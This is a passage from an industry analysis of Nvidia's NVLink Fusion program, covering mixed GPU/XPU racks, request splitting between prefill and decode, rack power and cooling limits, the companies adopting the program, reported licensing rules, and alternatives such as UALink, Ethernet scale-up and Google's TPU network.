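| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Trains models and processes prompts |
| Groq 3 LPX | 256 LPUs | Speeds up answers together with GPUs |
| Vera CPU | Up to 256 CPUs | Runs the programs that AI agents write |
| BlueField-4 STX | Flash storage | Keeps the KV caches of old conversations |
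| Spectrum-6 SPX | Ethernet or InfiniBand switches | Connects the racks |

XPU racks and GPU racks have the same dimensions and use the same kinds of power and cooling connections. Each rack forms a separate NVLink domain and exchanges data with the others over the scale-out network. Nvidia's 2025 drawings label each accelerator position "Rubin/XPU", which leaves open whether one domain could contain both. The mixed systems Nvidia has described since then put XPUs and GPUs in separate racks.

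The LPX rack does a job that many XPU designers also want their chips to do. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin opens Agentic AI frontier*, GPUs and LPUs work together on every layer of the model for every token of the answer. They have to exchange data constantly. An XPU rack can instead generate the whole answer itself, so the GPUs only need to send it their results once per request.

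This division makes sense because the two phases strain different parts of a chip. In the first, prefill, the accelerator processes all of the prompt's tokens together. It can use each parameter it reads from memory for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is usually the limit. In the second, decode, it produces one token at a time for each user and must reread the parameters for every token. Memory and network speed often limit it, even when it serves many users at once. A hyperscaler could therefore design an XPU for decode, with fast memory and less arithmetic capacity, and leave prefill to GPUs.

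### One chatbot request on two racks

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a 10,000-token document and a question about it. The model stores 100 kilobytes of KV cache per token, or 1 gigabyte for the whole prompt. The GPU and XPU racks both contain Vera CPUs and Nvidia's network parts.

1. The text arrives through the data center's Ethernet switches at a server that runs Dynamo, Nvidia's software for dividing requests among accelerators. The server's CPU turns the text into tokens, and Dynamo chooses a GPU rack and an XPU rack.
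2. Spectrum-X switches carry the tokens to a BlueField-4 DPU in the GPU rack. The Vera CPU passes them to the GPUs over NVLink-C2C.
3. The GPUs process the prompt and exchange partial results through the copper spine and the NVLink switches. They produce the KV cache and the first token of the answer.
4. NIXL, Nvidia's library for moving inference data, arranges the transfer of the cache. ConnectX-9 cards in the GPU rack read it from the GPUs' HBM and send it through Spectrum-X switches. Cards in the XPU rack write it into the XPUs' HBM.
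5. The XPUs compute the next token. At each layer, data crosses the UCIe wires to Nvidia's chiplet, then travels through the spine and the NVLink switches to the other XPUs.
6. The token goes to the Vera CPU over C2C, or over PCIe if the XPU has no C2C. Vera turns it into text, and the BlueField-4 sends it through the Ethernet switches to the user. Steps 5 and 6 repeat until the answer is complete.
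7. The DPU can then send the KV cache to an STX storage rack, in case the user asks another question.

The handover in step 4 takes little time, because one 800-gigabit card can send the gigabyte in about 10 milliseconds and several cards can share the work. If the GPUs process 50,000 tokens per second, they finish the prompt in 0.2 seconds. If the XPUs then generate a 500-token answer at 500 tokens per second for this user, the whole request takes about 1.2 seconds. Without the XPUs, it would take about 5.2 seconds if the GPUs generated the answer at 100 tokens per second.

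The two kinds of chip may store the cache's numbers in different formats or divide the cache among a different number of chips, in which case software has to convert between the two. Each rack also needs a copy of the model's parameters.

Request splitting does not depend on NVLink Fusion. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia and the chip company Cerebras announced a system in which Nvidia's GB300 GPUs process prompts and Cerebras's CS-3 machines, which are not NVLink Fusion systems, generate the answers. Dynamo coordinates them, and the companies gave no benchmarks, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). For an XPU, NVLink Fusion mainly contributes the fast network in step 5 and the rack around it.

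### Nvidia's case for reusing MGX

Nvidia argues that a new rack design can cost a hyperscaler billions of dollars and take years. The customer has to design trays, cooling, power and management systems. It then has to find dozens of suppliers for hundreds of thousands of components, and one late part can delay the whole project.

Many of these suppliers already exist for MGX. ServeTheHome's *This is the NVIDIA MGX 44RU Manifold for Liquid Cooling* found eight vendors with their own versions of the same manifold, and the cabinet maker Rittal (2025) takes orders for a ready-made MGX rack. Jack Luoh of the manufacturer Quanta said in Nvidia's August 2026 post that Vera Rubin assembly was almost fully automated, and that an XPU with NVLink Fusion could reuse most of the investment.

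Timing may matter more, because power lines and buildings take years and a hyperscaler has to plan them before it knows when its XPU will work. If both kinds of rack fit the same space, the hyperscaler can build the data center, fill it with GPUs and install XPU racks later. MediaTek's Vince Hu made this point in the same post, saying customers can "decouple the development of their XPU" from the rack.

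The people Nvidia quotes all work for its partners or customers, and nobody has published the cost of an XPU rack with and without MGX. The savings are probably largest for companies like d-Matrix, which would otherwise have to develop a liquid-cooled rack at this scale. StorageReview reports that d-Matrix expected to finish the Raptor's design by the end of 2026 and have the first racks available in the fourth quarter of 2027. Amazon already builds racks for its Trainium chips, so it has less to save on basic engineering. But it also runs many MGX racks with Nvidia's GPUs, and it cites a common rack for Trainium and GPUs as a benefit.

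An operator can replace a GPU rack with an XPU rack of the same size, but the GPU's programs won't run on the XPUs. The swap only helps if the operator has enough work that already runs on XPUs.

### The limits of a fixed rack

The board, the XPU package and its cooling plate all have to fit into a standard tray only 4.4 centimeters high. A tray might hold only two very large XPUs, for a total of 36 in the rack. Half of the spine's connections would then go unused, unless each XPU had two chiplets and Nvidia's software supported that arrangement.

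Power is another limit, but published figures differ. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* gives a target of 330 kilowatts per rack for the power systems that support Vera Rubin NVL72. The cloud company Spheron estimates in its *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Guide* that the rack uses 190 to 230 kilowatts and cites a ceiling of 250 kilowatts for liquid-cooled racks. The 330-kilowatt target may include spare capacity.

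| | 2,000-watt XPUs | 3,000-watt XPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 72 XPUs | 144 kW | 216 kW |
| 36 Vera CPUs at 450 watts | 16 kW | 16 kW |
| Left for everything else, of 250 kW | 90 kW | 18 kW |
| Left for everything else, of 330 kW | 170 kW | 98 kW |

"Everything else" includes 9 switch trays, 144 network cards and 18 DPUs, which would need far more than 18 kilowatts. So a 3,000-watt XPU would be realistic only with the higher limit.

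Thousands of accelerators often start and stop computing at the same moment, and these sudden changes in power also strain the electrical grid. The Vera Rubin rack has capacitors that store 400 joules per GPU, enough to run a 2,000-watt chip for 0.2 seconds. The GPUs monitor the charge in the capacitors and adjust their power use to match. An XPU would need similar circuits and software to get the full benefit.

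The coolant enters an MGX rack at 45 °C, which is warm enough that many data centers can cool the water with outside air and need less refrigeration. But warm water leaves less room for the chip to heat up. A chip that has to stay below 95 °C, for example, can be at most 50 degrees warmer than the incoming coolant. At 2,000 watts, the package and cooling plate can therefore add no more than 0.025 degrees per watt, and at 3,000 watts only 0.017. Colder water would relax this limit, but the XPU racks would then need a different cooling supply from the GPU racks next to them.

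Nvidia's planned new generation of racks, Kyber, could also force a tray redesign, because it connects trays differently and a tray for today's rack probably won't fit. The delay James reported would give XPU designers longer to use the current tray.

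## Who is building these systems, and how far do they depend on Nvidia?

No company appears to have shipped an NVLink Fusion rack with its own accelerators by early December 2026. Amazon is the largest adopter, and it expects servers with its Trainium4 chip to reach production in the second half of 2027. Most of the other participants have said they will use the program or help customers use it, but have no finished chip.

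### How far each adopter has got

A company usually announces a chip, finishes the design, sends samples to customers for testing and then ships it in volume. The table gives the latest stage each company has made public for its NVLink product.

| Company | NVLink Fusion product | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium4 accelerator | In development, production planned for the second half of 2027 |
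| d-Matrix | Raptor accelerator | In design, first racks planned for late 2027 |
| Rebellions, with SK Telecom | R200 accelerator | Announced |
| Marvell | Customers' XPUs and scale-up networking | Announced |
| MediaTek | Customers' XPUs | Design service announced |
| Samsung | Design and manufacture of customers' chips | Service announced |
| Arm | CPU designs with NVLink-C2C | In design |
| Intel | x86 CPUs with NVLink | Announced |

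### Amazon and Trainium4

Amazon announced plans to use NVLink in December 2025. ServeTheHome quotes Nvidia as saying that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was designing its Trainium4 chip for NVLink 6 and the MGX rack, as the first of several generations. In August 2026, Nvidia repeated that Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip company, would support NVLink Fusion from Trainium4 onward.

On December 1, 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said Trainium4 will have ten times the computing speed of Trainium3 in FP4 (a 4-bit number format), five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory capacity (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Amazon originally aimed for an improvement of at least sixfold (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances*).

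Garman also said that the chip-level performance "we're seeing" was higher than Amazon had projected. His wording may mean Amazon is testing real chips, but engineers also describe simulation results this way.

Garman did not mention NVLink when he gave the 2027 date. In December 2025, SemiAnalysis researchers warned of a possible delay only to the NVLink version of Trainium4, which implies that Amazon was planning at least one other version. The first Trainium4 servers could therefore use a different network.

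Amazon will depend on Nvidia for years whatever it decides about Trainium4. Garman said AWS already had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and planned to deploy 2 million more over the next two years. Those would fill about 28,000 racks of 72 GPUs each. But Amazon replaces some of Nvidia's parts even in its Nvidia-based servers. Its new Vera Rubin servers use Amazon's own EFA networking and Nitro cards, as Trainium4 racks will.

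### Marvell's possible part in Trainium4

Marvell may have a role in Trainium4, but no company involved has confirmed it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell*, AWS is Marvell's largest custom chip customer, and Marvell helps develop the Trainium series. The article does not link Marvell to Trainium4 specifically.

Burke (2026) writes in *Will NVIDIA Investment Accelerate Marvell's XPU Growth?* that the Nvidia partnership lets Marvell support customers such as AWS, which plans to use NVLink Fusion in Trainium4. Burke offers no evidence that Marvell is working on Trainium4, and a cloud company can change design partners between generations. Marvell could also sell cables, optics or companion chips for Trainium4 servers without designing any of the accelerator.

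Burke counts 18 "XPU sockets" in Marvell's pipeline, but Marvell said in June 2025 that only 5 of these were for accelerators, the chips that would need Nvidia's NVLink chiplet.

Marvell has not announced a working XPU on NVLink either. It had a good opportunity in June 2026, when Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined Matt Murphy on stage at the Computex trade show. ServeTheHome's *Marvell Computex 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026) reports that Murphy showed the Teralynx T100 Ethernet switch and a switch with co-packaged optics, and that Huang described NVLink Fusion as a way to fuse the two companies' platforms. The coverage mentions no XPU connected to NVLink, which is unsurprising because Marvell had first offered the technology to customers only 13 months earlier.

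### Rebellions and SK Telecom

Rebellions is a South Korean startup that designs AI accelerators, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs). On November 8, 2026, Nvidia announced that Rebellions would use NVLink Fusion and the MGX rack for its next chip, the Rebel R200. The mobile operator SK Telecom plans to install the systems in its AI data center, with support from South Korea's science ministry.

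Nvidia, SK Telecom and Rebellions signed a memorandum of understanding, a type of agreement that usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy or deliver anything. The memorandum calls for connecting Nvidia GPUs with Rebellions' NPUs, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026). De Looper's *Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom sign NVLink Fusion MOU* (2026) reports that the R200's specifications are still undisclosed.

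SK Telecom wants to sell the output of these systems as "sovereign tokens", according to *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)* ("SKT combines Nvidia GPUs and Rebellions NPUs") by 안, 박 and 권 (2026). Public agencies and companies would send requests to models running in South Korea without buying chips or building data centers. SK Telecom's technology chief said that many Korean AI services still run on servers abroad.

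It is awkward to call a system "sovereign" when it uses a foreign company's network. Rebellions' chief executive, Park Sung-hyun, argued that a country doesn't need to make every part itself, as long as it takes part in the core of the supply chain and controls its data and infrastructure. With NVLink Fusion, South Korea would have its own accelerator and keep the data at home, but Rebellions would depend on a US supplier, Nvidia, for the switches it needs to build more racks.

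### MediaTek, Samsung and the CPU makers

Several companies in the NVLink Fusion program sell the same kind of help as Marvell. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer that has been a partner since May 2025, can develop XPU architectures that customers bring to it. In September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek*, Nvidia agreed to invest $3.5 billion in MediaTek's convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. MediaTek will now use NVLink Fusion for custom accelerators, local AI systems and cars.

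Samsung joined NVLink Fusion in October 2025 and offers both design and manufacturing on its 3- and 2-nanometer processes, giving customers an alternative to TSMC. Arm joined in November, and SiFive, which designs RISC-V processors, joined in January 2026. Arm and SiFive mainly license designs to other companies, which still have to turn them into finished CPUs. Intel agreed in September 2025 to build x86 CPUs with NVLink for Nvidia, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel.

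A customer can therefore choose its design company, factory and type of CPU. These choices do little to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, because none of these partners has announced an NVLink switch.

### The two reported license rules

In its article on the Marvell investment, Tom's Hardware writes that NVLink Fusion "is starting to look like a tax on custom ASICs". It reports that every NVLink Fusion system must include at least one Nvidia product, such as a CPU, GPU or switch, and that Nvidia decides which partners can license NVLink technology. Nvidia therefore earns money even from racks that customers build to avoid its GPUs.

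The article gives no source for either rule, and Nvidia doesn't state them in its August 2026 overview of the program, but both are plausible.

The first rule would change little for a rack of 72 XPUs, because the customer has to buy Nvidia's NVLink switches anyway. It would matter more to a customer that wanted NVLink-C2C only, for example to connect its own CPU to its own XPU, and used Ethernet between the XPUs. Such a system might contain no Nvidia chips, which the reported rule would forbid.

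The second rule follows from Nvidia's ownership of NVLink, because a company normally decides who may license its technology unless it has promised to license everyone. StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA Expand Collaboration on NVLink Fusion Blackwell and AI Factories* describes even Amazon as a licensee.

Nvidia has a financial reason to be selective. Suppose, hypothetically, that it earns $3 million from a GPU rack and $400,000 from the switches and chiplets in an XPU rack. If the customer would otherwise have used another company's network, Nvidia gains $400,000. If the customer would otherwise have bought GPUs, Nvidia loses $2.6 million. Let p be the share of NVLink Fusion racks whose buyers would not have bought GPUs. The program pays off only if

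400,000 × p > 2,600,000 × (1 − p)

which means p has to be above about 87%. With these numbers, Nvidia would want to license companies that are certain to build their own chips and turn away those that might still buy GPUs. It could also accept a lower p if customers bought Vera CPUs and network cards as well, because each rack would then bring in more.

Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips directly to customers from late 2027, and chief executive Andy Jassy expects the business to be worth billions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers*. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that these sales will start with Trainium3, which uses Amazon's own network and needs no NVLink license. If Amazon later sold Trainium4 racks with NVLink, they would compete directly with Nvidia's GPU racks while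 using Nvidia's switches. It is not public whether Amazon's license agreement allows this.

### How a customer becomes tied to Nvidia

A customer can leave NVLink fairly easily before it designs its chip. After that, the compute die contains logic for Nvidia's version of the CHI messages, the boards have connectors for Nvidia's cable spine, and the customer's programmers have adapted Nvidia's communication software. Changing networks would mean altering all three, and a new chip takes about two years.

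During that time, Nvidia controls the price, supply and speed of the switches. It showed the risk of this in October 2026, when it cut the NVLink speed of its Rubin GPU. If the cut also applies to XPUs, Trainium4 would have ten times Trainium3's FP4 computing speed but a network only 25% faster.

Nvidia's main reply is that customers get a working system sooner. CC Lee of Annapurna Labs said in the overview that NVLink Fusion lets Amazon use the "proven NVL72 rack design". Park of Rebellions said that copying Nvidia's links, switches and racks would take three to four years and an enormous amount of capital, according to 안 and colleagues. He was speaking at the event where he signed the agreement, but the estimate is believable for a startup. The R200 might be two generations out of date by the time Rebellions finished such a network. Amazon would save less time because it already has its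 own scale-up network.

Lee also said Amazon would have "access to multiple suppliers". This is true of the frames, pipes, power supplies and cables in an MGX rack, but a shortage of Nvidia's switches or chiplets would still stop production.

Nvidia also argues that a common rack lets operators change their mix of GPUs and XPUs. This flexibility gives Nvidia a sales opportunity, since operators can order GPUs if an XPU is delayed.

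The common rack doesn't tie customers completely to NVLink, because Nvidia also offers an Ethernet version, MGX ETL. A hyperscaler that switched to it would need new chips and trays, but probably not a new building.

### Marvell as "Switzerland"

Murphy told the Computex audience that Marvell was "the Switzerland of the industry" and worked with everybody. He had just explained that most of Marvell's revenue comes from connectivity, so Marvell can sell to companies whose processors compete with each other.

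Nvidia's investment in Marvell doesn't give it much power to change this, since its preferred stock doesn't let it vote for directors. Google, whose TPUs compete with Nvidia's GPUs, has a warrant to buy nearly three times as many Marvell shares as Nvidia can get by converting its preferred stock.

Nvidia's stake in Marvell could grow, however. Burke notes that Nvidia had put $4 billion into two optics companies, Coherent and Lumentum, before the Marvell deal. Marvell has agreed to buy Lumentum with its own stock, so any Lumentum shares Nvidia still owned when the purchase closed would presumably become Marvell shares.

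Marvell's neutrality means a customer could use NVLink in one XPU and Ethernet in the next, while keeping the same design company and many of the same memory and communication circuits. It doesn't help a customer whose NVLink chip is already finished, because Marvell can't supply the switches that chip needs. Marvell also has fewer networks to offer since it canceled its native UALink switches.

### UALink, ESUN and Ethernet

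UALink, backed by AMD, Intel and Broadcom, was supposed to be the open alternative to NVLink. Its first specification lets up to 1,024 accelerators connect over 200-gigabit lanes. Any chip company can build a switch to that specification, so customers could in theory choose between several suppliers.

UALink switches have been slow to arrive. At the time of the Marvell investment in spring 2026, UALink had not shipped in production hardware, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia had NVLink in large numbers of racks. By December, Marvell had left UALink and other adopters were leaving too. A hyperscaler that chose native UALink now would risk finishing its XPU before a suitable switch was in volume production. UALink over Ethernet is safer because it uses a more common kind of switch.

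Ethernet is the more realistic choice for a new XPU. ESUN, an Open Compute Project effort that began in October 2025, aims to standardize how Ethernet works inside a scale-up network. Its founders include Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell, AMD, Meta and Microsoft. Customers don't have to wait for the standard, because Broadcom introduced an Ethernet switch for scale-up networks, the Tomahawk Ultra, in July 2025. It delays each packet by about 250 nanoseconds.

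Ethernet can match NVLink's bandwidth, at the cost of more cables. NVLink 6 at its production speed carries 12 terabits per second each way for every accelerator, which takes 60 Ethernet lanes at 200 gigabits. The largest current Ethernet switches, such as Marvell's T100 and Nvidia's Spectrum-6, have about 500 of these lanes. Ten switches could therefore connect 72 accelerators, with six lanes from each accelerator to each switch:

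72 accelerators × 6 lanes = 432 lanes per switch

Nvidia's rack needs 36 of its smaller NVLink switch chips for the same job. But Ethernet lacks NVLink 6's two-way signaling, so the Ethernet rack would need 8,640 pairs of copper wires (72 × 60 × 2), compared with 5,184 in Nvidia's. The thicker cable bundle would be harder to fit and have more connections that can fail.

Ethernet also has less mature support for small reads and writes, and not every Ethernet switch can add up partial results in transit. If an XPU relies heavily on either capability, NVLink may well be worth the dependence on Nvidia.

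Broadcom, which has stayed out of NVLink Fusion, is the obvious supplier for a customer that wants to avoid Nvidia, since it both designs XPUs and makes network switches. Tom's Hardware reports that Counterpoint Research expected Broadcom to have 60% of the market for AI chip design services in 2027. If that forecast is right, most custom accelerators will come from a company outside Nvidia's program. But a customer that gets both its XPU and its network from Broadcom may end up depending on Broadcom instead of Nvidia. If the network uses Ethernet, the customer could buy the switches from Marvell or Nvidia instead.

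### Private designs

Google has the longest record of building accelerators without NVLink. It has developed TPUs with Broadcom for more than a decade and designed its own scale-up network for them. That network connects up to 9,216 of its 2025 Ironwood TPUs, compared with 72 chips in an NVLink rack.

Google reaches this size by connecting each chip directly to six neighbors in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges join up. Data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 8 chips, a message between two random chips takes about six steps on average, two in each dimension, whereas every message in an NVLink rack crosses one switch.

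Google's layout is efficient when software can arrange the work so that most data moves between neighboring chips. It is less suited to mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may need to send data to any other. Each message then crosses about six links, which leaves less capacity for other messages. Google can limit this problem by choosing which chips do which work, because it controls the hardware and much of the software.

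*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs, both private designs, match or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens in InferenceX, a public benchmark. This cost covers both buying and running the hardware. The paper attributes Trainium3's result partly to its chip design and partly to Amazon's cheap supply chain. A hyperscaler therefore doesn't need NVLink to build a competitive accelerator.

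But the GB300 is no longer Nvidia's newest system. Garman said AWS's new Vera Rubin servers have two and a half times the inference performance of its GB300 servers. Unless they cost two and a half times as much to own and run, they will produce cheaper tokens than the GB300, and Trainium3 could lose its lead.

Amazon also keeps improving its systems that don't use Nvidia's network. On December 1 it introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a chip that keeps its data in fast on-chip SRAM. Dotson reports that Amazon's Ergo model generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. Amazon, unlike Rebellions, could therefore fall back on its own designs if the NVLink version of Trainium4 were late. It could also use them to bargain with Nvidia over price.

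Most companies can't afford to develop a private network. They could still buy one, since Amazon will sell Trainium directly, giving them an alternative to both Nvidia's GPUs and an XPU of their own.

### What Marvell and Nvidia would lose

Marvell and Nvidia would lose different sales if customers chose these alternatives.

| Customer's choice | Marvell would lose | Nvidia would lose |
|---|---|---|
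| Marvell XPU with Ethernet | Any NVLink-related networking sales, but it could sell its own switches | NVLink chiplets and switches, and perhaps the CPU and network cards |
| Marvell XPU with native UALink | The scale-up switches | The same parts |
| Broadcom XPU with Ethernet | The XPU, but perhaps not the optics | The same parts |
| Google's TPU | The main accelerator, but not the companion chips | Nearly everything in the rack |
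| Trainium3, bought from Amazon | The chance to design an XPU for that customer | Nearly everything in the rack |
| Nvidia's GPUs | The XPU | Nothing |

Marvell's main risk is that a customer picks another design company, while Nvidia's is that the customer picks another network. Their interests would conflict most if a customer chose a Marvell XPU with an Ethernet scale-up network. Marvell would keep the XPU business and could also sell its own switches, but Nvidia would lose the NVLink sales it wants from the partnership. Nvidia could recover part of that loss if the customer used an MGX ETL rack with Spectrum-X switches.

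A customer that returned to Nvidia's GPUs would hurt only Marvell. Huang acknowledged this possibility at Computex. ServeTheHome paraphrases him as saying he was fine with customers who just wanted to buy Nvidia.
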